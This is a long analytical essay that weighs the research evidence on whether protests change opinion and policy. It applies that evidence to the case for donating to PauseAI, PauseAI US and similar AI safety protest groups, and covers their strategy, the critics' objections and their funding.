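The Women's March figure is the least reliable of the three. Rain did not predict attendance at the march, so the researchers used a more complicated mix of weather variables. Dickens then halved their estimate to put it on the same scale as the others, although the rule he cites seems to require doubling it. Without the Women's March the average is 1.14 points, and with hypothetical null results added it is 0.58 and no longer statistically significant.

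Dickens was 90% confident that protests work in certain contexts. In the comments he put his confidence in the meta-analysis at perhaps 75%, and said the rest of his 90% came from weaker evidence. The 90% is reasonable for such a limited claim, since a few real successes would make it true.

He judged that Ozden and Glover's summary claims were sound, though their "strong" confidence could reasonably be lowered to "medium". He was more critical of how they treated individual studies. They had described an observational comparison of counties as mimicking an experiment, and had treated a correlation between European protests and election results as causal. They also reported that Black Lives Matter protests had raised the Democratic vote by 5.6 points for each 1% of the population who protested. The current version of the study gives 3.3, but they may have used an earlier one.

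Dickens agreed with a commenter that this was good evidence for very large American protests and very little for smaller ones. All the protests in his review were nationwide, so their aims already had wide support. Holly Elmore, who organises protests for PauseAI US, replied that she would not have changed her mind much whatever he had found. She thought a study of a few historical cases could not control for enough variables, and that such studies leave out much of what protests do for a movement, such as showing commitment.

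### Fourteen protest waves

A large study that Dickens did not discuss had much less encouraging results. Gethin and Pons (2024), in *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, used a database of nearly every American protest from 2017 to 2022 to identify 14 waves, on subjects including guns, immigration and climate change. They compared national opinion before and after each wave began, and also compared counties with more and fewer protests.

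Tweets and Google searches about the protesters' issues rose sharply but fell back within two weeks. For most of the protest waves, Gethin and Pons estimated effects on policy views and voting intentions that were close enough to zero to rule out large ones. The exception was Black Lives Matter after the police killing of George Floyd, though those results varied with the method. Protest size does not explain the difference, because the 2017 Women's March drew more people but had no consistent effect.

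Dickens left out the movement that worked best in Gethin and Pons's data and kept one that did not seem to work at all. Both results on the Women's March can be right, since the march may have changed votes for female candidates without changing the views that Gethin and Pons measured. Their approach has an advantage over collecting separate studies because they chose protests by how suddenly activity rose, not by fame or results. This largely addresses Peacock's worry about selection. Their finding of one success in 14 makes Dickens's hypothetical null results look less pessimistic than he thought.

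Their comparisons between counties would miss influence that spreads through national media, and their comparisons of the weeks before and after a protest would miss slow change. Earth Day may be an example of slow change. In surveys taken from 1977 to 1993, its effect was 1.67 points among people who had been under 20 on Earth Day, nearly twice the figure for all adults. This is also evidence of a long-term effect on opinion, which Ozden and Glover had rated "low" and Dickens thought no natural experiment had tested.

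Studies of climate protest are more favourable. The Climate Emergency Fund cites German research in which protests made some previously unconcerned people concerned about the climate and did not backfire in any part of the population. It also cites a study that found that the Green Party made gains where school strikers had protested. The fund has an interest in the answer, but Thomas-Walters, Scheuch and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view in *The Impacts of Climate Activism*, a review of 50 studies. They found strong evidence that activism moves public opinion and media coverage in its favour, though the effect varies with the place and the tactics.

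### Violence, disruption and moderate groups

The clearest evidence that protests can backfire concerns violent ones. The fall of 5.56 points in the table comes from Wasow (2020), who used rainfall to study violent protests in the 1960s. Averaging this result with the other three reduces Dickens's estimate of the effect of protest to 1.06 points, which is no longer significant. He thought it fair to separate violent from peaceful protest because the difference was large and laboratory studies also suggested one. Gethin and Pons also report, in a revised version of their paper, *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, that protests generally cause no political backlash unless they turn violent.

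Nonviolent disruption seems to harm protesters' popularity more than it harms their cause. In experiments with British, American and Polish participants, it lowered support for the protesters but not for their demands. These results fit the Just Stop Oil polling and suggest that XR's poor ratings are weak evidence of damage to climate policy.

Unpopular groups may even help more moderate ones, which researchers call a positive radical flank effect. In November 2022 Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. Social Change Lab's *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups* compares surveys taken two weeks apart, before and after the campaign. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also came to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a conventional environmental charity, and to support it more. This is suggestive, but people were not randomly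 assigned to hear about the protest, and those who followed the news closely may have been warming to environmental groups anyway. Social Change Lab also saw signs of polarisation, and thought the effect might be strongest in large movements, where the public can easily tell radicals from moderates. In their second report, *What makes a protest movement successful*, Ozden and Glover rated the evidence for a helpful radical flank as weaker than that for nonviolence and large numbers.

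Experts think the value of disruption depends on the cause. Social Change Lab surveyed 120 academics who study social movements for its *Expert survey on social movements and protest*. Of these, 69% thought disruptive tactics were effective for issues with high awareness and high support, such as climate change, but only 30% thought so for issues with high awareness and low support. 90% thought nonviolent climate protests aimed at governments were at least somewhat effective. Academics who study movements may be inclined to think movements matter, so the gap between 69% and 30% is more useful than the 90% figure.

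### From opinion to policy

Evidence on policy is thinner. Some policymakers Ozden and Glover interviewed thought most protest movements had little impact, but they named a few that had changed British policy on animals or the climate. In an experiment with Belgian members of parliament, those who saw news reports about a protest moved towards the protesters' position by about 0.4 points on a 10-point scale, by Ozden's reading of the graph. The experiment measured what politicians said they thought soon after seeing the news, and their votes in parliament are harder to change.

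The Tea Party study comes closer to such a test. Members of Congress from places with dry weather on the day of the rallies later voted more conservatively, by about two points on a conservative lobby group's scale. Gethin and Pons found that Black Lives Matter protests increased legislative activity on racial issues, but that the other protest waves had minimal effects on the policies politicians proposed and adopted.

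Public approval may be a poor guide to these effects. Duckman, Manekin and colleagues (2025), in *Race, Violence, and the Effectiveness of Protest*, found that violent protests drew disapproval but also a policy response. White nonviolent protesters won more approval than Black nonviolent protesters, but only the Black protesters got a response. If that holds elsewhere, polls could make a successful protest look like a failure, or the reverse.

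Earth Day is the only case in Dickens's review where researchers measured a physical result. Counties where it rained on 22 April 1970 had more birth defects about ten years later, and rain on other days had no such effect. This statistical link is very strong, but how protests might have affected health is still unclear. The proposed explanation is that weaker local protests led to weaker environmental protection and dirtier air. However, of the five pollutants examined, only carbon monoxide differed significantly, and two differed slightly in the wrong direction.

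Thomas-Walters and colleagues found only suggestive evidence that climate protest affects policy and emissions, and the XR estimate depends on both effects. The research on opinion makes it more believable that XR influenced policy at all, but it does not help determine XR's share of the credit.

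## Does the case carry over to funding PauseAI and other AI safety protest?

In his 2021 paper, Ozden named AI as one of the causes that might suit a new protest movement. In 2022, he and Glover called existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) a more speculative application of their findings. Donors who worry about AI can use the argument for early funding, but not the figures, which are all about carbon.

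Most of the discussion concerns two groups with similar names. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in 2023 as an online network of volunteers. It now has more than fifteen national groups and a small paid staff led by Maxime Fournes, who worked in deep learning for about ten years. It wants a binding international treaty to pause the development of advanced general-purpose AI. Its members march, train organisers, brief politicians and email their representatives. Da Rui and Fournes put the total cost of this work by mid-2026 at less than $600,000 in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, an appeal for donations.

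PauseAI US is a separate organisation, led by Holly Elmore. It also protests for a pause, but it concentrates on Congress, where it has employed a lobbyist and run letter-writing campaigns. In May 2025 it asked supporters to write against a proposed ten-year moratorium on AI regulation. A donation to either group therefore pays for much besides protest, and research on protests is evidence for only part of what it funds.

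### Why some donors give

Dickens, who later reviewed the evidence on protest, chose PauseAI US as his main donation in 2024. He thought researchers were unlikely to work out how to make very capable AI safe before companies built it, so he preferred to fund campaigns to slow development. He was 60% confident that, with equal funding, lobbying policymakers would do more good than campaigning among the public. But almost nobody was funding protest, and he believed large funders disliked it, so he expected an extra dollar to do more good if spent on protest. He planned to give $30,000 to PauseAI US, $5,000 to PauseAI and $5,000 to a small group that tests messages about AI risk. He ranked PauseAI US above PauseAI because most of the leading AI companies are American.

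In 2025 Dickens planned to give PauseAI US another $40,000. His review had made him "pretty confident" that peaceful demonstrations help, though he was less confident about small ones. A year of AI protests had produced no big visible effect, which he counted slightly against them, and he thought the group's letters to Congress might be its most important work. He also called campaigning for a global ban a bad plan, but less bad than the others he knew of. This is a much weaker claim than Ozden's, since Dickens could be right to donate even if the protests will probably fail, provided the alternatives are worse.

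Elmore values protest as a show of commitment. She also tells people who join AI companies that it is morally wrong to help build something they think may destroy humanity.

PauseAI's appeal is more strategic. Da Rui and Fournes argue that experts have already persuaded some politicians, who still do nothing because no voters raise the subject. At a conference PauseAI held in the European Parliament in February 2026, one member, Saskia Bricmont, agreed with the group but asked for more public support. Da Rui and Fournes think a pause needs five things:

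- visible public support, so that leaders gain by signing a treaty
- agreement among experts and other elites that pausing is responsible
- political will in several major powers
- a technical and legal plan that is ready to use
- an organisation able to turn a sudden event into political action

They say PauseAI can help with all of these except elite agreement and the technical plan. Since the event could come at any time, the organisation has to exist beforehand.

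Like Ozden in 2021, Da Rui and Fournes borrow from the movement strategist Bill Moyer, who thought a lasting movement needs four kinds of participant. Citizens make concern respectable, reformers work inside institutions, rebels force an issue onto the agenda, and change agents organise the public. PauseAI sees itself as a change agent and uses marches to show how many people care. Da Rui and Fournes admit that Moyer's scheme is a rule of thumb, so it describes PauseAI's role but is not evidence that the role is needed.

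One reader objected that politicians sometimes act without public pressure, and cited the US administration's ban on Fable, an Anthropic model. Fournes conceded that it would be too strong to say policymakers never act without an organised public, but maintained that a lasting international pause needs one, because companies and governments have much to gain from continuing and one president can undo another's orders. PauseAI also accepts that the international moratorium on human cloning came about without a strong constituency. Bricmont's remark is only weak support for the theory, since asking for more public support is also a polite way to decline.

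Da Rui and Fournes's emailing tool lets supporters contact a representative in under a minute, which is in tension with their claim that politicians notice constituents who have taken time out of busy lives to write. The easier a message is to send, the less it shows about how the sender will vote.

### The opening in autumn 2026

In September 2026, something like the event PauseAI had been preparing for happened. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reported that a researcher at Anthropic put the risk of human extinction in the next ten years above 10%, and that campaigners took the warning to Downing Street. Stories about AI agents hacking companies were also in the news. Foot's *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (2026) reported that tens of thousands of people joined PauseAI UK's campaign within days. The group's director, Joseph Miller, recalled that only two people had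 come to its first protest in 2023.

On 21 November about 1,000 people marched to Downing Street with PauseAI UK. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, reported that PauseAI called it its largest rally so far, and the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS gave the same attendance in *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*. The previous record was about 300, in London in February. Attendance more than tripled in nine months, which is impressive, but if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than one in twenty of the new supporters marched. Many of them presumably live far from London. Still, people who worry about AI do not easily turn out to protest. In the headline of *PauseAI* (2026), a profile of an organiser published that September, the German newspaper Walsroder Zeitung asked why so few people who fear AI take to the streets.

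A company insider and a run of alarming news caused most of the surge, much as school strikes and a UN report helped XR in 2018 and 2019. PauseAI did not cause the surge, but it can claim that it was ready to receive new supporters.

Established organisations with members and mailing lists can evidently also take up the issue quickly, which weakens the argument that donors must build a dedicated movement in advance. In the United States, Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted only about two dozen protesters on 17 September. A month later a coalition held a nationwide walkout for a freeze on AI development, with a rally outside OpenAI's headquarters (KQED, *‘Freeze AI Now’*, 2026). The partners named in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* include the Sunrise Movement, the Women's March and National Nurses United, but neither PauseAI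 nor PauseAI US.

XR itself has now joined the protests against AI, marching to Downing Street on 5 December with a group called Pull The Plug. Mills put the crowd in the hundreds. In its invitation, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, Pull The Plug objected to data centres, surveillance, misinformation and the theft of copyrighted work, but did not mention extinction.

### Objections to the AI protest groups

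Climate protesters could point to a scientific consensus, and XR was largely asking the government to act on what its own advisers accepted. AI researchers disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, so a minister who refuses a pause can find experts who support that decision. PauseAI replies that eminent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have warned of the danger, and its German group got 152 professors to sign a call for "red lines" on AI. This support makes the concern respectable but falls short of a consensus, and PauseAI, in its own list of conditions, treats expert agreement as something others must supply.

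Another worry is that hostile campaigning will alienate allies inside the companies. A commenter on Dickens's 2024 post imagined executives deciding, at a critical moment, whether to put 10% or 20% of their AI systems to work on safety. If they had come to associate safety with people who hated them, they might choose the lower figure. The commenter preferred to prepare for a pause campaign later, when the danger would be more obvious. Dickens replied that the commenter was assuming that the safety problem is fairly easy, progress is gradual enough to allow such a decision, and executives are open to persuasion. But he said the comment had made him less certain. The research on disruptive protest does not settle this, because it measured the reactions of the public, not those of the protesters' targets.

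Some critics object to how the groups behave. In February 2024 PauseAI US protested against OpenAI "working with the Pentagon". One critic, who runs the message-testing group that Dickens also chose to fund, called the protest's message deceptive. The critic said OpenAI was only helping a Pentagon research agency with open-source cybersecurity tools and discussing how to prevent suicide among veterans. The critic thought donations to PauseAI US did net harm, and also complained that PauseAI's website made an exaggerated claim about hacking, which PauseAI corrected. Dickens agreed that the protest's message was misleading, but did not think Elmore had meant to deceive anyone. He lowered his opinion of the group slightly and kept it near the top of his list.

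In 2026 another critic accused Elmore of repeated personal attacks on people in AI safety, saying she had attacked them for going to a conference that Anthropic employees attended and had likened them to a supporter of slavery. An employee of PauseAI US defended confronting people who work for AI companies, and said the group's priority was getting volunteers to meet congressional offices. Another reader looked through Elmore's posts, liked many of them and considered donating. The dispute is damaging on PauseAI's own theory, because groups that organise the public need reformers to turn pressure into policy, and the critic said the attacks made cooperation hard. PauseAI cannot easily avoid the damage by stressing that it is separate from PauseAI US, since few outsiders will distinguish the two.

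### Members' grievances and political capture

A director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other complaints about AI. The group still tries to focus on extinction when it talks to politicians and journalists. That may be harder at a march. Da Rui and Fournes wrote that people who came to the February march because of present-day harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord" in the discussion afterwards. An attendee disputed this, saying that nobody seemed to change their mind and that the organisers had agreed on the demand beforehand. The attendee also said that PauseAI's speaker at the march did not mention extinction.

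Protesters with different concerns may still help if they all want AI companies to slow down. But politicians could satisfy most of them with rules on copyright or data centres, without regulating the most powerful systems.

Someone else passed on a darker version of this worry from a private discussion. If amateurs build a lot of political support, more skilled actors may take control of it. The example given was the Interstate Commerce Commission. The US government set it up to restrain the railways, but the railways may have used it to limit competition. AI companies might similarly form a sham safety body and use it to block their rivals and exempt their own research. The person who raised this concern thought it was worth guarding against but not reason enough to stop campaigning.

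PauseAI replies that good organisation can prevent capture. It plans to keep its demand precise, with help from policy groups, and to avoid siding with any party. National groups must follow a charter and a code of conduct, and the central organisation can withdraw their right to use the name. PauseAI also hopes its members will be alert to capture. When a volunteer suggested ethical investment guidelines for AI companies, a colleague who had worked on climate campaigns warned within minutes that companies could exploit the guidelines as they had exploited green labels.

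These rules give PauseAI control over its own chapters, but the threat described comes mostly from outside. PauseAI can revoke a chapter's licence, but it has no such power over a politician or another group that leads a larger march. Its better reply is that public anger about AI is growing anyway, so a donor who refuses to fund PauseAI will not prevent a movement and will make it more likely that others set that movement's aims. The autumn's events support this, though they also suggest that PauseAI may end up a small part of whatever movement emerges.

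### What carries over from climate protest

Most evidence on protest comes from nationwide protests or movements with at least 1,000 active participants. PauseAI UK reached about 1,000 people on one day in November, so at best it barely meets that threshold. The American walkout was more like the protests in the natural experiments, but neither PauseAI group is among its listed partners.

The way those protests worked may not carry over either. The Tea Party probably helped Republicans by getting sympathisers to the polls. PauseAI avoids siding with a party, so even if its marches motivate supporters, it is unclear whom they would vote for. It also avoids XR's tactics of occupations and mass arrests because it wants its protests to look mainstream. This lowers the risk of a backlash but probably also attracts less attention per protester.

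Ozden's largest source of benefit has no obvious equivalent in AI safety protest. Four-fifths of the average behind his factor of 12 came from hundreds of local councils, each of which could promise to cut emissions regardless of what the others did. Councils cannot pause the training of an AI model. They may be able to obstruct a data centre, but PauseAI is wary of being associated with local opponents of data centres, whom it says parts of the industry are trying to discredit.

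A pause also has to cover every country where a company could build the most advanced systems, above all the United States and China. PauseAI has no organised presence in Asia and leaves America to PauseAI US. One reader who otherwise liked its strategy gave this as the main reason for not donating, and guessed that a treaty would be three times more likely to succeed if American rather than Australian policymakers pushed for it. Volunteers replied that smaller countries can press both powers, and may be able to propose terms that neither would see as surrender. Britain hosted the first AI safety summit in 2023, which also gives it some standing to convene talks. These are reasons to think campaigning outside America has some value, but not that it is the best use of additional donations.

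AI safety protest also has less time to work. Most of the councils in Ozden's estimate had until 2030 to keep their promises, and late cuts in emissions would still be worth something, whereas a pause that comes after companies have built a dangerous system may be worth nothing. Fournes was at least 80% confident that ten times the resources would let PauseAI build a large and effective movement in under two years, but even that might be too slow.

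The parallel with early funding is better, though not exact. Ozden wanted donors to pay for the year before a group launches, and PauseAI is three years past that point. It has survived the stage at which most groups collapse, so it should have better odds than an untested team. But XR's central organisation brought central London to a halt within its first ten months, having spent about as much as PauseAI did in three years. PauseAI spread its money over many countries and worked on a subject that few people cared about until recently. Now that AI is so prominent, it could probably achieve more than it has so far.

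That prominence could also reduce the need for EA donors, as fame did for XR. PauseAI UK's new supporters could replace those donors if even a small share give regularly. The French group already supports itself and has more than a hundred paying members.

### Why there is no figure like tonnes per pound

An estimate for AI protest would have to look something like this:

benefit of a donation = change in the chance of a pause × reduction in catastrophic risk from a pause × value of avoiding catastrophe

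Ozden could start from policies that governments had adopted, but no government has agreed to a pause, and nobody can observe how much safer a pause would make the world. A $1 million donation that raised the chance of a treaty by one in 10,000 would be worth a hundred times as much as one that raised it by one in a million, and researchers could not tell from polls or interviews which effect a donation had.

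Partial success is also hard to value. Half of a planned cut in emissions brings roughly half the benefit, but a pause that binds only half the leading AI companies might achieve little, or let the more reckless half take the lead. Weaker results, such as safety testing, may still help. PauseAI UK organised an open letter about Google DeepMind's failure to give Britain's AI Security Institute early access to one model. Da Rui and Fournes note that Google gave the institute early access to a later model a couple of months after the letter. Donors would hope for this kind of change, but the timing alone does not show that the letter caused it, and there is no agreed way to estimate its effect on risk.

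Dickens built a rough model in 2024. It assumed that a donation, like a vote, matters only if it tips the result. His median guess was that making advanced AI safe would cost $100 billion and that the world would spend $1 billion, with enormous uncertainty about both. On those numbers, funding policy work was about three times as cost-effective as funding technical research. Somewhat more pessimistic assumptions raised this to more than 1,000 times, but research was the better choice if he assumed a nearly even chance of solving the problem without regulation. He called the numbers made up and said he had decided to support policy work before building the model.

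Ozden compared protest (XR) with lobbying (CATF), but the model does not. The nearest equivalent to CATF is ControlAI, which lobbies politicians directly and also wants to stop the race to superintelligence. Fournes says ControlAI's budget is about ten times PauseAI's. That supports the claim that PauseAI is neglected, but donors may have judged ControlAI better.

### Where the money stands

PauseAI said in mid-2026 that its money would last until October. It later announced a donation that would fund it for about two more months, until December. Da Rui and Fournes asked for $300,000 a year to keep the central team running, about $1 million to expand as planned, or $3.5 million to add regional organisers, public affairs staff and paid advertising.

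Dickens thinks large funders have been cautious. In 2024 he wrote that Open Philanthropy, one of the biggest funders of AI safety, preferred respectable-looking groups and avoided those that worked against AI companies. This was his interpretation, not the funder's stated policy.

If the money runs out, PauseAI plans to go back to relying on volunteers. Its Australian group says it would carry on regardless, and its French group has its own income. The $300,000 would therefore mainly buy coordination between national groups, so its value depends on how much less those groups would achieve without a central office.
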